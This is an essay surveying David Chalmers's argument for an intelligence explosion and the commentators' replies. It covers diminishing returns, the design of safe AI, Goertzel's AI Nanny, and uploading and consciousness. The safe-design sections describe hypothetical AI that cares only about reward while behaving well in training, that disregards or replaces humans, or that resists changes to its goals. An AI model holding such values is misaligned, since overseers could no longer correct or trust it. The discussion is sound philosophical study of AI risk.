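McDermott's main objection was that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because they require each system to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount, δ. He is right about the definitions, but if gains shrink, eventually no system can build another that is better by δ, and the series ends there. The disagreement is therefore about whether each system can always build the next one, as the proportionality thesis asserts and McDermott doubted. The journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a misunderstanding, so the published wording may not represent his view fairly.

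McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI can work without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method was unlikely to lead all the way to AI++, but he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new ones. Even if people were close to the best possible algorithms, he argued, machines could still gain from speed and numbers. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He wrote that such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, if not as far as people are above mice.

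Five years is about 158 million seconds, so to finish in one second, this being would have to do the work of hundreds of people at 158 million times their speed. Chalmers didn't show that any hardware could do this. The Manhattan Project also had to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thought would have sped up that work much less than it sped up the calculations.

The difference between thinking faster and thinking better also divided Chalmers's supporters. He counted the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the four commentators who endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly. The economist Robin Hanson, another commentator, thought Hutter's response was the best apart from his own. But Hanson reported in a blog post, *Hutter on Singularity*, that Hutter wasn't sure anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to faster, though he was sure there was plenty of room for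 improvement overall. Hutter also asked whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion, since the inhabitants of a simulated world would see no change if everything in it sped up equally. Chalmers thought people probably would notice an explosion, because some processes would not speed up and better algorithms would change how they thought. He agreed that speed and intelligence are hard to separate.

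Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher and wholehearted supporter, was impatient with the abstract debate. In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), he argued that work on self-improving AI was already well beyond what many philosophers and futurists knew. His main example was the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Chalmers was cautious because practical versions lagged far behind the theory and researchers tend to make bold claims for their own frameworks. Chalmers's caution was justified, since today's leading systems learn from data and don't improve themselves by proof. Schmidhuber's complaint that many philosophers were underestimating the pace of the field has held up better.

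The physicist Frank Tipler went further and argued that the laws of physics require a singularity. On his account, the universe must end in collapse, and only artificial intelligence could survive long enough to steer the collapse as the laws require. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the physics, though he expected most physicists to question it. He also pointed out that Tipler had given no reason why the machines would have to be more intelligent than people, so even if Tipler was right about the collapse, he hadn't shown that there would be an intelligence explosion.

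At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience said that what goes for designing machines might also go for teaching people, which was closer to the central question than most of the commentators came. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good's argument, in which a superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thought it far from clear that anyone could train a superteacher. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he expected the limits of the human brain to reduce the gains further.

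The parody shows that Good was too quick to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Both arguments have the same form, and nobody expects teaching to produce an explosion, so the form alone can't establish the conclusion. A defender of Good has to explain how designing AI differs from teaching. The best candidate for a difference is that a teacher must work with the brain the pupil already has, while a machine that designs machines can change the hardware as well as what runs on it. That removes one cause of diminishing returns, but there may be others.

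Ned Block, who was not one of the commentators, raised a related doubt. According to the blog post *The Singularity, Again*, he suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. If so, a machine that improved one trick might be no better at finding the others. Chalmers's version of the argument that doesn't rely on the notion of "intelligence" only partly answers this doubt, since an explosion in one capacity might do little to improve the others.

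### Thorstad's case against compounding

To Chalmers's disappointment, none of the commentators examined the proportionality thesis, but Thorstad has since done so. He granted that machines might reach roughly human intelligence and disputed only how fast they would improve. He objected that Chalmers's one historical example, Turing's design of a computer, dates from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, so it can't show that gains will hold up over many rounds of improvement. He also objected that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since plenty of people in Turing's day may have surpassed him in intelligence without coming close to his skill at computer design. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

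Thorstad then argued that the thesis is probably false over the long run, mainly because good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, and they kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

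These figures are less damaging to Chalmers than they look. The period contains about 21.5 doublings, so to offset an eighteenfold fall in productivity, research effort had to grow by

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14,

or about 14% per doubling. Now suppose that machines did all the research, and that their research effort rose in proportion to the number of transistors. Effort would double each time when it needed to rise by only 14%, and progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. What matters is whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

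Whether it would grow that fast depends on bottlenecks, which Thorstad also discussed. Better hardware requires mines, factories and energy, and these don't double in capacity whenever chips do. If one-tenth of a process can't go any faster, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest improves. This limit is a serious obstacle to growth that keeps accelerating, but less of one to the slower growth that Chalmers defended. If the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold increase took a year each, a tenfold speed-up would still cut the total to about five years. Bottlenecks would be a bigger problem for his argument if they reduced the size of each gain as well as delaying it.

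Thorstad's evidence about performance is harder to interpret. He cited a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also pointed out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But the chess and Go results are Elo ratings, so Ord's point about logarithmic scales applies to them, and they can't settle whether the proportionality thesis is true.

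Thorstad also warned against extending a trend just because it has lasted a while. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. He concluded that claims of sustained explosive growth are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence.

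How extraordinary it is depends on the growth rate. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, but only twenty if it doubled every two years. Chalmers's third premise, which allows decades, requires a rate closer to the second. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so researchers can begin to measure how much each improvement contributes to the next, which nobody could do when Chalmers and his commentators were writing.

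### Whether the conclusion would matter

Hanson had the opposite complaint to Thorstad's. He thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because ordinary progress would produce the same result. In rich countries, IQ scores had risen by about three points a decade for roughly a century (the Flynn effect), and civilisation as a whole had gained far more ability than any individual. In *When Is “Soon”?*, he contrasted Chalmers's "within centuries" with Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine in a basement that, over a weekend, becomes powerful enough to take over the world.

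Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the time limit. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Economic and cultural growth was more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it had taken about 100,000 years to produce an increase comparable to the gap between mouse and human. Chalmers said Hanson gave no argument for expecting another such increase within centuries.

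That isn't quite fair, because Hanson did point to a pattern. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people lived by foraging and about every thousand years once they farmed, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen. Each new era sped up growth by a factor of 65 to 100, and another jump of that size would bring doublings every two or three months. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third. Hanson also measured the ability of a whole civilisation, while Chalmers was asking about individual systems far more intelligent than any person. But the exchange does show that much of the interest of Chalmers's conclusion comes from the words "soon after", because without them a believer in steady progress could accept nearly everything the argument predicts.

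The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone could measure the intelligence that is supposed to explode. He argued that any scale people devise will be so centred on human beings that it will distort what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a scale would at least capture something people care about, so a vast increase on it would matter enormously. This is a good answer to the worry that the conclusion would be empty, but it doesn't help with the proportionality thesis, which may hold on one scale that people care about and fail on another.

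The two returned to the subject in a later Edge conversation, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, where Chalmers said that the roughly hundred billion human minds that have existed occupy only "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. That makes it unlikely that people are the best possible thinkers, but it doesn't show that a series of small steps leads from human minds to much better ones.

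The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepted more of the argument and drew a bleaker conclusion. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, which is roughly that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people, simulated people will far outnumber the rest, so any given person is probably simulated. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and people are living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings. He thought these beings would probably destroy the simulation before its inhabitants reached AI++ and became a threat. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, as scientists do now, and look only at the statistics afterwards. A simulation that nobody watches would pose little danger to its creators, so they would have no reason to stop it.

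Both men were guessing how beings they considered far beyond human understanding would behave, so neither had much evidence. Prinz also gave more familiar reasons for pessimism, such as disease, weapons and environmental destruction. Chalmers could accept all of these as defeaters. This protects his conclusion, but anyone who wants to know what will happen still has to estimate how likely the defeaters are.

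McDermott and Dennett also thought that other subjects deserved attention more than the singularity did. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He wrote that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

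## Safe design, uploading and consciousness

Chalmers asked how designers could make an intelligence explosion more likely to turn out well, without trying to predict whether it would. He distinguished what would be good for particular people from what would be good from a neutral standpoint. If machines replaced humanity, for example, this would be bad for humans, but someone who thinks more intelligent and complex lives matter more might call it an improvement. Most of his advice is about what would be good for humans.

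### Giving machines the right values

Chalmers preferred human-based AI, which starts as an emulation of a person or as an enhanced human brain. Such a system would probably have the same basic values as the person it came from. Human values are flawed, but people know the flaws well. The system's values could still change. An emulation that cares about its own survival might come to put emulations ahead of biological people, and designers could alter an emulation's values after making it. Chalmers also thought that other kinds of AI might well come first, and that nobody could realistically stop research on them.

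Another option is to build systems that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own. Chalmers thought these might be a useful first step, but he expected someone to create autonomous AI eventually, if only by emulating a brain. So he concentrated on what autonomous systems would value, using "values" for goals, desires and preferences of every kind. Designers might make a system value the fulfilment of human values, but then it could succeed by changing what people value. If they instead made it value the same things people do, it could compete with people for them.

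Programmers who write the whole system can also write its goals, for instance as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. With machine learning or artificial evolution, they control only the starting point, the algorithm and the training. Chalmers thought they could still influence values by rewarding some actions or selecting for them. This influence is limited, because different values can produce the same behaviour in training. A system that cares about people and one that cares only about the reward may act alike until circumstances change. He was especially worried about artificial evolution, since systems that evolved by reproducing successfully are not very likely to defer to another species.

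A powerful AI could be disastrous without being hostile. What happens after superintelligence arrives may depend largely on what it values. If it values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, it has no reason to spare people when they use land or energy that its research could use. Chalmers didn't expect humans to survive this in the long run. He thought their chances were unclear even if the system valued all conscious life, because it might not care whether that life was human.

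Good values in the first AI might also be lost before AI++. In a crisis, a system might have to build a powerful successor quickly, without time to get the successor's values right. Yudkowsky and others wanted designers to prove mathematically that a system, and every system it went on to create, would always have benign values. Chalmers considered such a proof an ideal to aim for but thought it optimistic to expect one for the first AI+.

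Chalmers suggested a "cautious intelligence explosion" as a more modest precaution. Designers would give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study these systems before deciding whether to build the next generation, which would have the same aversion at first. This would use one of Chalmers's own defeaters, an unwillingness to build successors, to slow the process temporarily. The approach requires much less than a proof of good values, but designers still have to instil the aversion reliably. Chalmers also acknowledged that financial or military competition might lead developers to ignore any constraint that slowed them down. He advised developers to test early systems in simulated worlds, though he thought nobody could contain a superintelligence.

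### Whether intelligence brings good values

These precautions would matter less if intelligent machines developed good values on their own. David Hume held that values are independent of reason, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

If Hume is right, a superintelligence could pursue any goal, and a good outcome depends on the values its makers give it. If Kant is right, and more intelligent systems are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". But later systems' values would also be harder to control, because those systems might reject their makers' values as irrational.

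Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain. He gave no direct argument for it, though he explained why Kant's view might offer little reassurance. Intelligence may not bring rationality in Kant's sense, particularly if that kind of rationality includes morality. Even if intelligence does affect values, it may not make them more moral. Chalmers also pointed out that designs that separate goals from reasoning are certainly possible, at least in limited systems. If they also work in highly intelligent systems, someone could build a dangerous machine even if Kant was right about fully rational beings.

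Chalmers wrote that "supermoral" machines would presumably be benign. But he also remarked that replacing humans might be good from a neutral standpoint. A perfectly moral machine might agree and act on that view, which makes his first claim less reassuring.

Philosophers remain divided about reason and value, so it would be risky for developers to rely on Kant being right. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. Of those who answered the question on practical reason, 39% accepted or leaned towards an Aristotelian view, 31% a Humean one and 19% a Kantian one.

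### Hanson's contracts and Goertzel's AI Nanny

Hanson thought it mattered more that machines obey the law than that they share human values. He saw the conflict between people and machines as another conflict between generations. Older people have always worried that the young will neglect them or abandon their customs, and in modern economies they protect themselves by saving for retirement and leaving bequests. People could likewise save for a future in which machines are more capable, and pay later generations to preserve certain loyalties. Over long periods, interest would make these savings enormous. Machines would hesitate to break these contracts, Hanson argued, because a breach might weaken contract law, on which much of their own society would depend. He admitted that this might not work in every case, but thought it far easier and safer than trying to prove that no descendant would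 ever have bad values.

Chalmers replied that the old and the young are much closer in power than people and AI+ systems would be. People might have too little to offer, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He gave the example of invading societies meeting indigenous ones. That example also weakens Hanson's point about contract law, because settlers often broke treaties with indigenous peoples while still enforcing contracts among themselves, and machines could do the same. Hanson's proposal therefore works only if the machines' values give them some reason to keep their agreements with people, so designers still have to get those values right.

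The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to delay the singularity to give people time to work out what kind they preferred. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would help abolish disease and scarcity and prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary.

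Goertzel's (2012) commentary on Chalmers, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, presented the AI Nanny as a way people might deliberately delay an intelligence explosion or prevent it for ever. He argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it. He disliked being governed as much as anyone, but he compared the Nanny to a government, which he found offensive but thought human nature made necessary.

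Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but he argued that an AI Nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time one exists, someone will probably have built a more intelligent AI without the restrictions, and the Nanny will be obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could ruin the plan.

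Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who also wrote about AI risk, objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any AI friendly, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*. Goertzel partly answered this by arguing that a system that barely changes itself avoids the difficulty of keeping its values intact through many rounds of self-improvement. But its designers still have to state its goals correctly at the start, and Goertzel conceded that he had no perfect solution to that. A mistake would also be very hard to correct, because the Nanny would control the world and resist changes to its goals.

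### Whether an upload would be conscious

If superintelligent machines arrive, Chalmers saw four possible futures for people: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration, in which people become superintelligent too. He much preferred integration. To keep up with the machines, people would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually and upload their minds. Destructive uploading might involve freezing a brain, recording it layer by layer and loading the results into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices might learn to imitate individual neurons and then replace them. Nondestructive uploading would copy the brain and leave it intact, but it needs much finer imaging than anyone has.

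Some commentators doubted that uploading was feasible. Greenfield pointed out that neurons constantly adapt, and Chalmers answered that a simulation could include the adaptation. Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied that an upload needs to match the brain only to within the brain's ordinary fluctuations, because it would then behave as the person might have behaved.

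Biological theorists of consciousness, such as Searle, hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers sided with the functionalists. He wrote that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but that nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he knew of no principled difference that would favour neurons.

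His main argument is about gradual replacement. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so if she said she was conscious before, she will go on saying so. Her consciousness must then do one of three things:

- It disappears suddenly, when surgeons replace a single part. They could replace that part in ten smaller steps instead, and then ask the same question about each step. Either the consciousness fades over the steps or one tiny component makes the difference between a full conscious life and none, which Chalmers thought extremely unlikely.
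- It fades gradually. At some stage she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing bright colours. She would be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience, without any fault in how her brain functions.
- It stays the same throughout, and the complete upload is conscious.

Chalmers found the third option by far the most plausible. He concluded that consciousness depends on organisation alone. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what something is made of, but a simulated computer is a computer. In his view, a simulation of a conscious system would likewise be conscious.

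The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what each neuron does, which Penrose, for one, would deny. A biological theorist can also accept that consciousness fades as silicon replaces neurons. On that view, the silicon parts keep producing the same words whatever happens to the experience, so the person's reports are no longer a reliable guide to it. Chalmers granted that this is logically possible but predicted that people would stop taking it seriously once they had partly uploaded friends who seemed normal. He may be right about what people would believe, but the friends would seem normal whether or not they were conscious.

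### How functionalism fits with the hard problem

Chalmers is known for arguing that physical processes don't explain consciousness, and some readers were puzzled that he was so confident that machines could be conscious. In his commentary, "The Mystery of David Chalmers", Dennett approved of the replacement argument and asked why it hadn't led Chalmers to conclude that there is no gap between physical processes and consciousness.

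Chalmers answered that which systems are conscious is a separate question from whether the physical facts about a conscious system explain its experience. His functionalism answers only the first. Someone can believe that a certain organisation always comes with experience and still find nothing in the organisation that explains why. The replacement argument shows at most that silicon and neurons are equal. Chalmers put this as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out", meaning that if there is a gap between neurons and experience, there is an equally large one between silicon and experience.

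This answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't show that the gap exists. Chalmers relied on other arguments for that, such as Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows everything about the physics of colour, but not what it is like to see red. Dennett also offered seven psychological explanations for Chalmers's view, including faith and fame. Chalmers replied that these could hardly explain why so many other people agreed with him, including Kurzweil, who also believed in both the hard problem and conscious machines. Bourget and Chalmers later found that 62% of the philosophers who answered thought there was a hard problem and 30% thought there wasn't. This makes explanations based on Chalmers's own psychology look inadequate, though it doesn't prove Dennett wrong.

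Richard Brown, another commentator, argued that a biological materialist could accept the possibility of zombies, which are physical duplicates of conscious people but aren't conscious themselves. If only biological brains are conscious, as this materialist believes, a perfect simulation of a person in a simulated world isn't conscious, and Brown counted the simulation as a physical duplicate. Chalmers replied that the simulation is made of silicon, not neurons, so it duplicates only how the person functions.

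### Whether the upload would be the same person

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the person who was uploaded. A perfect twin would have the original person's organisation and the same kinds of experience, but if the original were killed, they would not survive as the twin. So preserving a person's organisation is not enough to show that the person survives. Chalmers set out arguments both that destructive uploading is death and that it is survival.

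The pessimistic argument starts from nondestructive uploading. Suppose that a machine scans Dave and creates DigiDave, while the original body, BioDave, walks away unharmed. BioDave seems to keep Dave's house, friends and identity, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. The argument then runs:

1. When the original survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
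3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

An optimist might reject the second premise by saying a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave was gone, so Dave's survival would depend on what happens to somebody else. The optimist might instead say that DigiDave and BioDave are both Dave, but then they would have to be identical to each other, although they soon have different thoughts. Chalmers thought the best reply came from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on fission, in which one person splits into two. Dave would survive as both without being identical to either, and survival would be what matters.

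The optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon that works the same way, and after 100 months no biological brain is left. It is hard to believe that any single replacement turns Dave into a different person. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, the final upload is Dave.

An opponent could say that Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers answered that the matter in a normal brain also changes over the years, and few people think this slowly kills them. He then imagined the process taking hours, minutes and finally seconds instead of months. If Dave survives an upload that takes seconds, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant one.

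That last step is the weakest. An upload that takes an hour replaces about 0.003% of the brain every tenth of a second, while one that takes ten seconds replaces 1%. Chalmers considered a continuous stream of consciousness an extremely strong basis for saying that a person survives, but at some speed the stream may no longer be continuous. A pessimist can therefore accept gradual uploading and reject instant uploading, because the person's survival may depend on the intermediate stages. Similarly, people often say that a ship remains the same ship if sailors replace its planks one at a time, but that a copy built from scratch is a new one.

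Chalmers leaned towards optimism about destructive uploading but said he would hesitate before undergoing it. He was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. If uploading didn't arrive in his lifetime, he hoped that a superintelligence might reconstruct him from his writings and other records. He joked that writing about uploading might encourage later beings to rebuild him, "if only to prove me wrong".

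### Corabi and Schneider, Dainton and Blackmore

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive uploading. They argued that in destructive uploading, a person might be in Australia one moment and in the United States the next without passing through the places between, and that objects don't move like that. Chalmers offered Yale University as a counterexample, imagining that it moved to New Haven the moment someone issued a decree. The example shows that some objects can jump, but a university's location depends partly on what people decide. Chalmers himself had warned that questions about ships may be partly verbal in a way that questions about survival are not, and the same warning applies to universities.

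Chalmers had a better answer to Corabi and Schneider's objection that gradual uploading, too, involves a dramatic moment, when the computer assembles the data and the upload comes into existence. He explained that no such moment occurs, because a working brain is present throughout, first 99% biological, then 98%, and so on. They also argued that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, it could send the same stream to two places. Chalmers found this less obvious than they did, because each new part has to work with the rest of the original brain. If the process did produce two people, it would be another case of fission, which is a puzzle even without uploading.

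Dainton held that continuity of consciousness is what makes someone the same person over time. Because dreamless sleep interrupts the stream of consciousness, he added that a person who wakes is the one who fell asleep if they would have had a single stream had they stayed conscious. On this view, people survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading. Chalmers agreed that continuity is the best guide to survival, but he doubted that it settles who survives. He thought it conceivable that one self could replace another within a single stream. He also suspected that staying awake might itself change who survives, in which case what would have happened if the person had stayed awake can't show who woke up.

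The psychologist Susan Blackmore went furthest, arguing that there is no deep fact about whether a future person is oneself, and so no special reason to care about that person, though people may have other reasons, such as wanting their projects to continue. Chalmers was inclined to agree if there really are no deep facts about survival, but he found this special concern impossible to give up. If people came to care about their uploads as they care about their future biological selves, he wrote, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. In 2010 Chalmers had called destructive uploading "literally a life-or-death question", but if Blackmore is right, there is no deep fact about survival that the arguments about Dave could establish.

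### What philosophers think, and the case of language models

The PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers in 2009 didn't ask about uploading. It did ask about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. The answers, which Chalmers broke down by view of personal identity, were as follows:

| Respondents in 2009 | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 31% |
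| Psychological view (continuity of memory and other mental states) | 67% | 22% |
| Biological view (the same brain or organism) | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact view (something beyond both) | 33% | 47% |

The 2020 survey asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Bourget and Chalmers report that 27.5% of about 1,000 respondents accepted or leaned towards survival and 54.2% towards death. For the teletransporter case, the figures were 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. The survey covered many more departments than the 2009 survey and counted answers differently, so these figures don't show that opinion has changed. The difference between the two cases in 2020 may reflect doubts about whether a digital emulation would be conscious, since the teletransporter at least produces a living brain. The short description of the uploading case also doesn't distinguish gradual from instant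 replacement, which matters a great deal to Chalmers and Dainton.

In the same survey, 3.4% thought that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 39.2% thought that some future ones would be. Chalmers's replacement argument doesn't show whether language models are conscious, because it covers only systems organised like a conscious brain. His functionalism implies that the answer depends on how a model is organised, not on whether it runs on silicon. In a 2023 essay, he thought it somewhat unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious, partly because they lacked unified goals and a "global workspace", a central system that shares information among the parts of a mind. He thought that developers might well overcome such obstacles within a decade or so, and that people should take the possibility of conscious successors seriously.

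A language model's statements about its own experience are hard to use as evidence of consciousness, because it learned to talk about experience from what people have written. Chalmers has continued to work on this problem. PhilEvents' *USYD-NYU Philosophy Workshop* lists his talk "Introspection as a Guide to Consciousness in AI Systems" for July 2026 in Sydney.
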